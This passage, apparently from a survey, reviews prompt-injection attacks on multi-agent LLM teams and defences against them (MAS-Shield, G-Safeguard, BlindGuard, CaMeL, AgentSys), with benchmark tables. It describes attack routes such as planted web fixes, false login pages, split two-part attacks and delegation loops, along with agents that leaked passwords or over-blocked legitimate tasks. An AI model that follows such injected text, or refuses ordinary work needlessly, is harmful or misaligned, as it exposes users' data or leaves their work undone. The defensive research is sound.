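| Pipeline with feedback from the fifth agent to the second | First; second to fifth | 2 | 1 |
| Star in which every worker replies to the orchestrator | All five together | 1 | 4 |
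| Pipeline with a store that all five read and write | All five together | 1 | 4 |
| Mesh | All five together | 1 | 10 |

The store merges its users only because all of them can both read and write. If only the research worker could write to it and only the office worker could read it, the store would be an ordinary one-way link.

The number of levels is only an upper limit. An agent that reads web pages, and every agent downstream of it, can have a level no higher than that of the pages. The glove firm's chain begins with the research worker and ends with the office worker. It permits five levels, but all five agents must be at or below the level of a web page. The chain would be more useful if the fourth agent did the web research, because the first three could then keep higher levels.

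Some teams can also gain a level by separating steps in time. An orchestrator that writes all its assignments before reading any reply is trusted while it writes them and untrusted once it reads one. If the firm treats the orchestrator before and after reading as two agents, assignments flow down from the earlier agent and replies flow down to the later one, so there is no loop. But anything the orchestrator decides after reading the replies remains untrusted, including its choice of supplier.

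These counts apply to the links that actually exist, which may differ from those in the firm's diagram.

### Endorsement on the return links

The firm can recover levels without moving any link by placing endorsement checks on enough links to break every loop. A message that passes a check may move to a higher level, so the strict rule no longer applies to that link. The last column of the table gives the minimum number of checks needed for each agent to have its own level. In the pipeline with feedback to the second agent, one check on the feedback link is enough. In the star, the orchestrator forms a separate loop with each of its four workers, so the firm needs four checks.

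The firm can often protect the office worker with fewer checks, as long as they cover every route by which text from the web can reach that agent. In the star, one check on the research worker's reports covers every message route. In the mesh, the firm needs four, because the research worker can contact the office worker directly or through any of the other three agents.

A check on any link can break a loop, and the best link to check is usually the one whose messages can be shortest. Suppose a drafting worker sends letters to a reviewer, which sends back comments. Nobody can reduce a letter to a few fixed values, but the reviewer's comments could come from a list such as "accept", "price missing" and "too long". Ordinary software can enforce that list, much as it could enforce the declared fields in AgentSys. The drafting worker could then keep a higher level than the reviewer.

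The protection is then only as good as the check. Suppose an LLM reads the research worker's prose reports and misses 5% of planted texts. If its errors are independent, an attacker who plants text on 20 pages has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance of getting at least one past it. The firm's diagram, with a trusted orchestrator above an untrusted worker, would look the same whatever the miss rate.

### Checks at every handoff

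In an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Paul and Nandy tested controls that leave the topology unchanged. Their system has six agents: an orchestrator and one each for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They consider 14 attack routes: three through user input, four through tool outputs, four through messages between agents and three through manipulation of the orchestrator. Four of the six agents could be pushed beyond their assigned role in at least one way, even with protective instructions in their system prompts.

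| Control | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Signed messages with a record of contributors | Injection through messages between agents falls by 91% |
| Cleaning of text at every agent boundary | Injection through tool outputs falls by 78% |
| Tools limited to those each role needs | No agent can gain extra privileges |
| Detection of unusual message patterns | Catches 84% of cascading attacks |

Together, the controls cut the overall injection rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Injections through tool outputs originally succeeded 43% of the time, and a 78% reduction leaves about 9.5%, more than twice the overall rate. Tool outputs therefore probably remain the weakest point, unless the other controls also help with them.

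Limiting tools by role is the most dependable of the four controls because ordinary software can enforce it without judging any text. But it would not prevent the theft of the glove firm's order history, which requires only the office worker's own tools. Signatures would not prevent it either, so the firm would depend on the cleaning step and the pattern detector, both of which rely on judgments about what looks suspicious.

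Paul and Nandy also report that adaptive attackers succeed more than 85% of the time against defences with a single mechanism. This is a good reason to combine controls, but it does not show how the combination would perform against an attacker who knows all four.

### Guarding the most central agents

Instead of checking every agent, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MAS-Shield*, concentrate on those that occupy central positions in the topology. They score each agent by

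importance(i) = degree(i) + betweenness(i) + closeness(i).

Degree is the number of links an agent has. Betweenness measures how often the agent lies on the shortest routes between others, and closeness measures how near it is to the rest of the team. MAS-Shield puts the three measures on a common scale and selects the top 30% of agents.

Three small models, drawn at random from a pool of auditors, then read each selected agent's output. If all three approve, the output goes on. If any of them objects, a panel of stronger models decides by majority vote. When the auditors find a bad output, MAS-Shield checks the agents upstream to find the source.

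The tests used six workers running Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of them malicious. The attacks included misinformation, changes to an agent's role and attempts to bypass its safety rules. Across four sets of questions and five topologies, attacks lowered accuracy by an average of 22 points, and MAS-Shield restored 20 of them. These averages were calculated from the published results. The next table shows the percentage of common-sense questions answered correctly under different ways of choosing which agents to check.

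| Topology | No attack | Attack, no defence | Random agents checked | Central agents checked | All agents checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 91.46% | 67.86% | 87.74% | 90.64% | 91.03% |
| Ring | 88.91% | 65.44% | 87.22% | 87.55% | 87.35% |
| Tree | 90.68% | 65.27% | 86.38% | 89.31% | 90.15% |
| Star | 91.75% | 68.73% | 85.67% | 90.78% | 91.12% |
| Mesh | 90.93% | 68.79% | 90.07% | 90.13% | 90.41% |

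Choosing central agents helps most in the star, where it beats random choice by five points. It makes almost no difference in the ring and mesh, where all agents are equally central. Graph measures seem to do better here than in MESA's channel ranking, perhaps because an agent can answer a common-sense question without records that only another agent holds.

Centrality is a poor guide to the glove firm's risks, however. In the star, the orchestrator scores highest and the four workers tie, although only the office worker can send the order history to an attacker. MAS-Shield also skips the agents upstream if the auditors approve the orchestrator's output, so it could miss planted text that the orchestrator had saved to memory without repeating it in a message. An attacker can also use a published scoring formula to work out which agents are likely to go unchecked. *Illusion* (2026), which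 proposes a way to hide a team's topology, warns that exposing it makes attacks on critical agents easier.

The auditors can fail too. MAS-Shield assumes that fewer than a third of them are malicious, which allows one in the pool of six used in the tests. An output escapes the panel only if all three small models approve it. If each model independently missed a planted text 30% of the time, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. But the main tests used Qwen-3-14B for all of them, so if one misses a text, the others probably will too.

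Depending on one judge can be worse than having no defence. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues let malicious workers and auditors cooperate, teams with a single judge answered 49% to 60% of questions correctly, compared with 65% to 69% for undefended teams under the ordinary attack. MAS-Shield kept accuracy between 88% and 91%. The glove firm should expect similar trouble if it relies on a single LLM to endorse messages.

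Without an attack, the small models wrongly objected to 10.9–12.7% of outputs, but the panel reduced the false-alarm rate to 1.9–3.1%. MAS-Shield increased running time by 13.9% without an attack and by 25.6% under attack.

### Cutting off a suspect agent

Other defences keep the designed topology but remove links during a job. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets the agents exchange messages for one round and then builds a graph of who said what to whom. A neural network trained on labelled attacks estimates the probability that each agent has been attacked. For the next round, G-Safeguard deletes every outgoing link from a suspect agent, which can still receive messages but cannot influence the other agents.

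In the main tests, some agents deliberately spread wrong answers. The table gives the attack success rate on common-sense questions in a chain.

| Model | At the start | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.06% | 45.93% | 27.50% |
| GPT-4o | 22.00% | 34.17% | 23.33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.40% | 52.22% | 35.33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.25% | 50.00% | 28.84% |

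With three of the four models, G-Safeguard kept the rate close to its starting value. It stopped wrong answers from spreading but corrected few of those already present. Its effect also depends on the model and the attack. Against attacks through tools, it cut the rate from 36.54% to 2.96% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 69.61% to 60.77% for Llama 3.1 70B.

Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, remove the need for labelled attacks. They train their detector on normal conversations, with random distortions added to some messages to imitate attacks. The detector represents each agent's message as a list of numbers *z*, together with information about its neighbours and the whole team. An agent's suspicion score is then

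score(i) = −(1/N) × Σⱼ sim(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ),

where N is the number of agents and sim measures similarity. The less an agent resembles the others, the higher its score. The table shows attack success after three rounds with GPT-4o-mini. "Wrong answers" refers to the same kind of attack as in the previous table.

| Topology and attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, wrong answers | 42.33% | 19.33% | 23.67% |
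| Tree, wrong answers | 33.00% | 18.67% | 24.00% |
| Star, wrong answers | 50.33% | 19.33% | 22.00% |
| Random links, wrong answers | 42.00% | 19.00% | 30.00% |
| Chain, tool attack | 48.00% | 10.24% | 16.38% |
| Tree, tool attack | 45.05% | 4.76% | 12.50% |
| Star, tool attack | 43.57% | 6.87% | 12.59% |
| Random links, tool attack | 39.78% | 5.14% | 17.69% |

G-Safeguard does better here, but it was trained on labelled examples of the attacks. When Miao and colleagues trained the detectors for one attack and then tested them against poisoned memory, BlindGuard had the lower attack success rate in the chain (9%, against 19% for G-Safeguard), tree and star, and the two tied when the links were random. BlindGuard also remained effective against a simple adaptive attack that made malicious answers sound more like normal ones.

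The main tests compromised exactly three agents and had the detector select the three most suspicious. This made detection easier than it would be for a firm, which will not know in advance how many agents are compromised. Miao and colleagues also tried a fixed score threshold and report competitive results.

The similarity score is harder to use in a team with distinct roles. Miao and colleagues found that BlindGuard sometimes flagged healthy agents that reasoned in an unusual style and missed malicious ones that stayed on topic. The glove firm's office worker writes about different things from the research worker, so it might look suspicious every day. This fits An and colleagues' finding that G-Safeguard disrupted MetaGPT, whose agents do different jobs.

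Removing links between agents also does not restrict their access to tools. If planted text has led the office worker to email the order history, cutting its links to colleagues will not stop the email. The firm would have to suspend the worker's access to the email account before the message goes out, but both detectors need at least one round of output before they can act.

A false alarm can do the most harm when it is about the central agent in a star topology. In one of Miao and colleagues' cases, a compromised worker sent a wrong answer to a healthy central agent, and BlindGuard mistakenly cut the central agent's outgoing links. The wrong answer went no further because the workers had no links to one another. Miao and colleagues say the topology helped to prevent the spread, but the cut also stopped the central agent from passing on correct information. They do not measure how this affected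 the team's work.

That case involved a multiple-choice question, which each agent could attempt alone. In the glove firm, an orchestrator that had been cut off could not assign work to the office worker, so the request for a quotation would never go out. By the loop argument, the five agents could now have five levels, but they could no longer work as a team. An attacker who only wants to stop the firm's purchases might try to get a healthy orchestrator flagged. The firm could reduce this risk by having a person confirm any decision to cut off the orchestrator, or by keeping a second orchestrator ready with an empty context.

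### Attacks split between agents

Handoff checks and suspicion scores work only if some message or agent looks suspicious. Arif and colleagues studied two-part attacks in which neither part needs to look suspicious by itself. One part is in the user's request, and the other is in an external agent that the attacker has tampered with. The harmful behaviour is meant to occur only when the system brings the parts together by routing the request to that agent.

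The tests covered three small open models in a star, a chain and a more general network without loops. When the attacker carefully chose where to place the parts of the attack, average success rose from 23–33% to 60–65%, depending on the model. The guard models tested, including several versions of Llama Guard, became much worse at detecting the attack because they inspected individual inputs or outputs. Restricting the agents' tools did not reliably stop it either.

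Arif and colleagues describe false activations as close to zero, but in one of their published settings the tampered agent produced the behaviour in half of the runs without the matching part in the request. They also simulated the routing and measured success by whether a marker appeared in the agent's output, so the rates do not show how often real harm would follow. Whatever the rates, a check that examines one message at a time cannot detect a problem that exists only when the parts are combined.

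A checker could instead read everything that is about to enter an agent's context together. But with an outside agent, the firm cannot see the hidden half. A label is more useful here because it depends on a message's source, not on whether the message looks harmful. The firm can mark everything from the freight company's agent as untrusted and accept only a delivery price in a fixed format. The tampered agent could still misuse whatever the firm sends it, so the firm should also keep the order history out of its requests.

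### Five questions for judging a defence

Yang and colleagues propose five questions for comparing defences: which path to block, what the defence can observe, what it can change and when, what it must trust, and what recovery remains possible. The table applies these questions to three of the options for the glove firm's star topology.

| Question | Fixed-format check on the research worker's reports | MAS-Shield | G-Safeguard or BlindGuard |
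|---|---|---|---|
| Which path should it block? | From web pages to the orchestrator and office worker | From central agents to the rest of the team | From a compromised agent to its colleagues |
| What can it observe? | Messages on one link | Outputs of selected agents | Messages between all agents |
| What can it change, and when? | It drops disallowed text before delivery | It can stop a bad output before it goes on | It cuts links before the next round |
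| What must the firm trust? | The software and the approved-supplier list | Most of the auditors, and their judgement | The detector and a complete message record |
| What may still need repair? | Orders based on false prices | Notes saved from unchecked outputs | Changed answers, saved notes and sent emails |

It is easy to be too optimistic about whether a path is closed. The fixed-format check, for example, covers the research worker's messages but not its notes in shared memory. Yang and colleagues warn that blocking one step does not close a path if another route remains open. The firm would need to apply the same check to the notes or stop the worker from writing to memory.

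Stopping further spread does not undo earlier effects. An agent that G-Safeguard cuts off may already have changed another agent's answer or saved a false account number. Jing and colleagues consider rollback much harder in a team than in a single agent once shared memory and topology are involved.

The answers can also change during a job. Yang and colleagues note that deployed teams may create new agents, reroute messages and transfer authority while running, yet 42 of the 44 evaluation studies they reviewed kept membership fixed. Adding a link from the last agent of a pipeline to the first would reduce five possible levels to one, so the firm needs to repeat the count whenever an agent or link appears.

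## Costs to task performance and coordination

Every defence that separates agents can interfere with legitimate work. In the glove firm, a job might fail because a filter discards a genuine quotation. The team might be too inflexible to respond when a supplier's website requires new customers to register first. Extra models and checks add computation. An agent might also lack context it needs. If the office worker is told only to send a particular file to a particular address, it cannot tell whether the clerk wanted that.

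Failed jobs and extra computation are fairly easy to count. Tests reveal a loss of flexibility only if their tasks require flexibility. Missing context can look like a security problem, because an agent with too little information may do something harmful.

### Eleven defences on one benchmark

Wen and colleagues compared AgentSys with ten other defences on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o-mini throughout. One of the ten, IsolateGPT, runs each application in its own sandbox to stop data moving between them. Another, Tool Filter, has an LLM choose the tools a request needs before work starts, and removes the rest. A third, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden. It flags an attack if the agent still proposes much the same tool calls, because the text the agent has read is then probably steering it. The table shows eight of the defences, with total token use where the paper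 reports it.

| Defence | Benign utility | Attacked utility | Attack success | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.54% | 48.27% | 30.66% | 0.82M |
| Tool Filter | 61.53% | 50.72% | 8.34% | – |
| Progent | 63.42% | 47.04% | 7.17% | 2.60M |
| DRIFT | 58.48% | 47.91% | 1.29% | 2.37M |
| MELON | 57.61% | 17.36% | 0.89% | – |
| PIGuard | 43.33% | 16.38% | 0.85% | – |
| CaMeL | 29.97% | 33.39% | 0.00% | 6.09M |
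| IsolateGPT | 6.25% | 6.39% | 0.00% | – |
| AgentSys | 64.36% | 52.87% | 0.78% | 3.25M |

Wen and colleagues combine security and utility in one score, benign utility × (1 − attack success rate). The undefended agent scores higher (44.06) than CaMeL (29.97). But the score omits how much a successful attack costs and how often one occurs, which both matter a great deal to a firm.

Suppose a share *p* of the firm's jobs meets an attack, and each successful attack does as much damage as *L* completed jobs are worth. If attacks are rare, a defence is worth having when

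*p* × *L* × (reduction in attack success) > loss in benign utility.

The next table applies this to the published rates, assuming one job in 1,000 faces an attack. The last column gives the smallest *L* at which the defence prevents at least as much loss as it causes, ignoring the extra computation.

| Defence | Attack success removed | Benign utility lost | Break-even damage, in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
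| Progent | 23.49 points | 0.12 points | 5 |
| Tool Filter | 22.32 points | 2.01 points | 90 |
| DRIFT | 29.37 points | 5.06 points | 172 |
| MELON | 29.77 points | 5.93 points | 199 |
| PIGuard | 29.81 points | 20.21 points | 678 |
| CaMeL | 30.66 points | 33.57 points | 1,095 |
| IsolateGPT | 30.66 points | 57.29 points | 1,869 |

These estimates of lost utility are rough, and Progent's loss is well within the noise of a 97-task benchmark. They also depend on fixed attack texts. Replacing AgentSys with CaMeL would reduce attack success by only another 0.78 points while reducing utility by 34 points, which looks like a very poor trade. It would look much better if an attacker found a text that got past AgentSys 30% of the time, because CaMeL's zero attack success follows largely from its structure.

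Tests without attacks understate how much MELON reduces task completion. It completes 57.61% of tasks when nobody attacks but only 17.36% under attack, when the undefended agent still completes 48.27%. PIGuard drops from 43.33% to 16.38%. An attacker could rarely steal the order history from a team protected by such a defence, but could stop most of the team's purchases by planting text that triggers it.

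Progent and DRIFT use about three times as many tokens as the undefended agent, AgentSys four times, and CaMeL 7.4 times. AgentSys's extra workers would use more tokens if each did not start with a short context. Dividing each total by benign utility gives the tokens used per completed task, and by this measure CaMeL uses nearly 16 times as many as the undefended agent.

### Why CaMeL did better in its own tests

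In the original CaMeL paper, the loss of utility was much smaller, from 84% to 77%. That evaluation used OpenAI's o3, and the difference in models is probably the main reason for the gap. Writing a complete program in advance, as CaMeL requires, is harder for a small model like GPT-4o-mini than choosing one step at a time.

Wen and colleagues also ran the rival systems themselves from published code, although a system's designers usually know best how to set it up. Ma and colleagues, for example, left CaMeL out of one of their evaluations because it needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks. There is no sign that Wen and colleagues deliberately set up the rival systems badly. At least one member of their team also helped develop IsolateGPT, PIGuard and DRIFT, the first two of which performed poorly.

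IsolateGPT's 6.25% is implausible as a measure of how sandboxing affects task performance. AgentDojo's tasks involve an average of only 1.38 applications, so most should not need to move data between sandboxes. The published software may have been poorly suited to the benchmark.

### Tasks that reveal their steps along the way

AgentDojo's tasks are mostly predictable, which favours defences that fix the agent's plan in advance. *AgentDyn* was built to remove this advantage. It has 60 tasks in shopping, software management and daily life, and 560 injection cases. Every task includes a step that the agent cannot foresee and a helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a bank might refuse a payment until the agent enters a one-time password from the user's inbox. The agent then has to follow an outside instruction to open an inbox the user never mentioned.

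The tasks are also longer, averaging 3.2 applications and 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 steps in AgentDojo. The table gives benign utility for three models and the attack success rate for GPT-4o.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Attack success, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.33% | 51.67% | 60.00% | 37.80% |
| DRIFT | 30.00% | 36.67% | 33.33% | 0.83% |
| Progent | 6.67% | 25.00% | 13.33% | 1.69% |
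| PIGuard | 10.00% | 11.67% | 11.67% | 1.67% |
| Tool Filter | 8.33% | 1.67% | 1.67% | 4.22% |
| CaMeL | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Tool Filter removes tools the agent later needs, such as the inbox, because they look irrelevant to the request. PIGuard cannot distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. DRIFT keeps more than half of the undefended agent's utility because it can revise its plan, although the first plan still constrains it.

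Progent's collapse is more surprising, since it lost almost nothing on AgentDojo. Longer tasks give it more chances to block a call the agent needs, but length alone cannot explain the loss. If Progent wrongly blocks each call with an independent probability *b*, a task with *n* calls avoids a wrongful block with probability (1 − *b*)ⁿ. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 4 tasks and the undefended agent 32, which fits a *b* of about 25% at 7.1 calls per task. But the same *b* would also have stopped nearly two-thirds of AgentDojo's tasks, which are shorter. *AgentDyn* attributes the loss to Progent's difficulty in assigning permissions across a larger set of tools, with errors that accumulate until it blocks almost every useful tool.

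Using better models with CaMeL did not help on this benchmark. Without a defence, GPT-5.1 completed 61.67% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.67%, but neither completed any with CaMeL. These models also had less to gain from protection, because attacks adapted to the benchmark's scenarios succeeded against undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 3.0% of cases and against GPT-5.1 in 5.6%. However, the researchers concede that their attacks are weak against recent models, so a determined attacker might do better.

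CaMeL's score of zero follows almost directly from how the benchmark selects its tasks, because it excludes any job that a fixed plan could handle. Ma and colleagues class 18 of the 60 requests as fully specified, meaning that the user states both the action and its details instead of leaving them to text the agent will read. An agent carrying out such a request can still meet an unexpected password check. The researchers also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, because they often stopped to do so. In the glove firm, an agent could reasonably ask the clerk about the password and then continue.

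The benchmark does not test AgentSys, although all four AgentSys authors worked on it. AgentSys might do better than CaMeL because its main agent can change its plan after each report. However, the agent would still have to declare a field for a helpful instruction before it had evidence that one existed.

### The price of suspicion

Some defences make agents wary of one another, which can reduce cooperation even when every message still gets through. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents, including one that managed the project and another that controlled the robot. Once work had begun, the researchers sent a malicious instruction to one of the other five. The attack succeeded if an agent ran code that would make the robot cause an explosion.

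One kind of defence added general safety instructions to every agent's system prompt. The other, called a vaccine, gave every agent a false memory of having safely handled a malicious message. Each had a passive version, in which agents refuse bad instructions, and an active version, in which they also warn other agents.

The laboratory survived 76.7% of runs without a defence, 83.3% with passive vaccines, 87.2% with passive instructions, 87.8% with active instructions and 90% with active vaccines. Each figure is an average across five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, with 36 runs per model. Active vaccines beat active instructions by only four runs in 180, too few to establish which is better.

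To measure cooperation, Peigné and colleagues took 30 agents, each with a history of seven messages, from undisturbed simulations and gave them unusual but harmless instructions. They recorded how often the agents complied across 5,400 combinations of agent, model, defence and instruction. The defences tended to reduce compliance, and with some models the safest agents were also the least cooperative.

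Peigné and colleagues call this a *potential* trade-off, and their caution seems right, because an agent can refuse odd requests and still do its job. The second experiment did not measure whether the laboratory's research suffered. None of the defences separated contexts or removed links. Structural defences like these, enforced by ordinary software, might avoid this particular trade-off. They can block useful messages, but they need not make agents distrust the messages they allow.

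### When specialists cannot see the goal

Dividing work can also remove a protection that a single agent has. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested 13 configurations with harmful requests from a malicious user. They used browser, programming and desktop tasks, and varied the agents' roles, links and memory while keeping the requests the same.

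In the browser tests, the four-specialist team had one agent each for navigating, clicking, scrolling and filling in forms. With stepwise oversight, a single worker performed one action at a time, and the orchestrator reviewed the result before choosing the next action. The table gives results for GPT-4o.

| Configuration | Browser: harmful tasks completed | Browser: benign utility | Code: harmful tasks completed | Code: benign utility |
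|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 92.9% | 9.4% | 58.0% |
| Stepwise oversight | 3.0% | 92.9% | 25.0% | 70.0% |
| Two specialists, star | 38.0% | 95.2% | 25.6% | 42.0% |
| Four specialists, star | 31.0% | 97.6% | 17.5% | 48.0% |
| Four specialists, chain | 16.0% | 95.2% | 42.5% | 56.0% |
| Four specialists, mesh | 7.0% | 81.0% | 20.6% | 54.0% |

A single browser agent refused 75% of the harmful requests at the planning stage, but the rate fell to 40% with two specialists. Hagag and colleagues explain that the orchestrator splits a harmful request into small steps without assessing the whole, so each specialist sees only a harmless-looking instruction to open a page or fill in a field. Their explanation fits the results from the browser mesh, where every agent could see the full goal and harmful completions were rare.

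The specialist browser teams are described as both more capable and more vulnerable. The evidence that they are more capable is weak, because they completed one or two more of the 42 ordinary tasks. Harmful completions rose from 10% to 38%, and this rise was clearly not visible in the ordinary task scores.

The effect of stepwise oversight evidently depends on the type of task. It appeared to help in the browser tests, but it raised harmful completions from 9.4% to 25.0% on programming tasks. The desktop tests provide no useful evidence about performance because no configuration completed more than one of the 50 ordinary tasks.

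Stronger models were mostly unaffected. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of harmful browser tasks in the tests of different roles, and none of the harmful programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 completed at most 7% of harmful browser tasks. The completion rate for Qwen3-VL, a weaker model in this respect, rose from 9% to 40% when two specialists shared the work.

These rates come from attacks by the user, so they do not carry over to injected content. Information layering treats the user's request as trusted and would not stop a dishonest clerk. With injected content, the user is honest and the danger comes from a web page, which separation can keep away from the other agents. The limited view does carry over, because an office worker that sees only "send this file to this address" cannot notice that the clerk never asked for this.

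The firm could reduce this problem by sending the clerk's original request to every worker along with its assignment. This would not break an integrity rule because the request is trusted, but the firm would have to remove any confidential details that a worker should not see.

### Private and shared memory

Hagag and colleagues also compared agents that kept private memories with agents that could all see the full history of actions, observations and reasoning. Each cell in the table gives the private-memory result first and the shared-memory result second, again for GPT-4o.

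| Team of four specialists | Harmful tasks completed | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| Star, browser | 31.0% → 33.0% | 97.6% → 95.2% |
| Mesh, browser | 7.0% → 8.0% | 81.0% → 97.6% |
| Star, code | 17.5% → 23.8% | 48.0% → 38.0% |
| Mesh, code | 20.6% → 15.0% | 54.0% → 62.0% |

Private memory did not measurably reduce task performance in the star, where the orchestrator already collects results and passes on what each worker needs. In the browser mesh, agents with private memory completed seven fewer of the 42 ordinary tasks, presumably because no central agent kept track of the work. If that explanation is right, a firm can isolate its workers' memories with less loss of performance in a star than in a mesh. The programming results support the same conclusion but come from only 50 ordinary tasks.

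The effect on harmful tasks is less consistent. With GPT-4o on programming tasks, sharing memory made the star team less safe and the mesh team safer. On browser tasks, sharing raised harmful completions from 35% to 45% with Llama 70B and lowered them from 3% to 1% with GPT-5.4. None of the memories in these tests were poisoned, so the figures don't measure the main security benefit of private stores.

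### Single agents and teams on hostile websites

In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) study a problem closer to the glove firm's, because their attacker controls only web content. They gave a single agent and a team of agents the same tasks and tools. In the team, a dispatcher chose one of five specialists, who could delegate work to one another, and only a credential manager could read the user's saved passwords.

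In one attack, a link in an email led to a false login page. In another, a shop reported an error and a planted forum post recommended a "fix" that sent the user's live session data to the attacker. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the attacker obtained the complete data. Each figure combines 36 runs under three conditions: ordinary prompts, prompts with added safety instructions (hardened prompts), and a mode in which agents reason before acting.

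| Model | Passwords: one agent | Passwords: team | Session data: one agent | Session data: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% | 58% | 67% |

Isolating permissions was not enough to stop the password attack. The shopping specialist could not read the passwords, but it asked the credential manager to log in, and the credential manager entered them on the attacker's page without checking the address. The credential manager was allowed to use the passwords but had not seen how the team reached the site.

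In the session attack, the file-handling agent downloaded the sensitive data and then returned control to another agent. When that agent later told it to upload the file, it no longer had the context that would have shown the file was sensitive. Clearing an agent's context between assignments can therefore remove useful warnings as well as injected text. If ordinary software had attached a confidentiality label to the file, the label would have remained.

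In the session attack, hardened prompts reduced how often single agents reached the planted post by 40–75%, but made almost no difference to how often teams reached it. Malla and Siby infer that no team member had enough context to see the danger early. This result comes from one of their three attacks. Even there, hardening helped the Claude Sonnet 4.6 team, which still reached the post but no longer leaked the session data.

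Some of the teams' apparent resistance came from mistakes. Malla and Siby examined 26 session attacks that failed against GPT teams, and in 22 of them an agent had wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool. Often another agent had the tool, but the first agent did not know which one to ask. Malla and Siby expect the same mistake to make ordinary jobs fail, which is plausible, but they did not measure this. On the other hand, single agents sometimes stopped at a checkout error, while teams handed the problem to another specialist and carried on.

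The third attack exploits delegation by using two web pages to lead a pair of agents to assign work back to each other until the software crashes. With the three conditions combined, it succeeded in 83% of runs with GPT-5.2, 69% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 50% with GPT-5.4 and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attack cannot affect a single agent, because it has no other agent to delegate to. Ordinary software could refuse to return a task to an agent that is still waiting for an answer, but that rule would also block some legitimate questions.

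### Which jobs tolerate separation

Separation harms task performance and coordination least when the firm knows in advance what steps a job needs and what each agent must report, as in comparing approved suppliers' prices, scheduling meetings or sorting invoices.

Separation reduces task performance much more when the material determines what to do next, as Jacob and colleagues found with their bug-fixing agent. It also works badly when a safe decision requires facts held by different agents, such as when the credential manager needs to know which website the user meant to visit.

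Opening an account with a new glove supplier is hard to plan in advance and hard to divide among specialists. The supplier's website may ask for a form, then an email confirmation, then a document the clerk did not mention, so a fixed plan would probably fail. Someone also has to check that the company asking for the document is the one the clerk chose. A team of narrow specialists might miss this and complete the registration on the wrong site.

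The firm can use different designs for different jobs. If 30% of its jobs are open-ended, and a fixed-plan system completes 77% of the predictable ones and none of the open-ended ones, the system would complete about 54% of all jobs. The firm could give the open-ended jobs to a more flexible agent that has no access to the firm's files, passwords or money. That agent could find a new supplier and fill in the public parts of a form, but a clerk would have to check the supplier's identity and supply the confidential documents.
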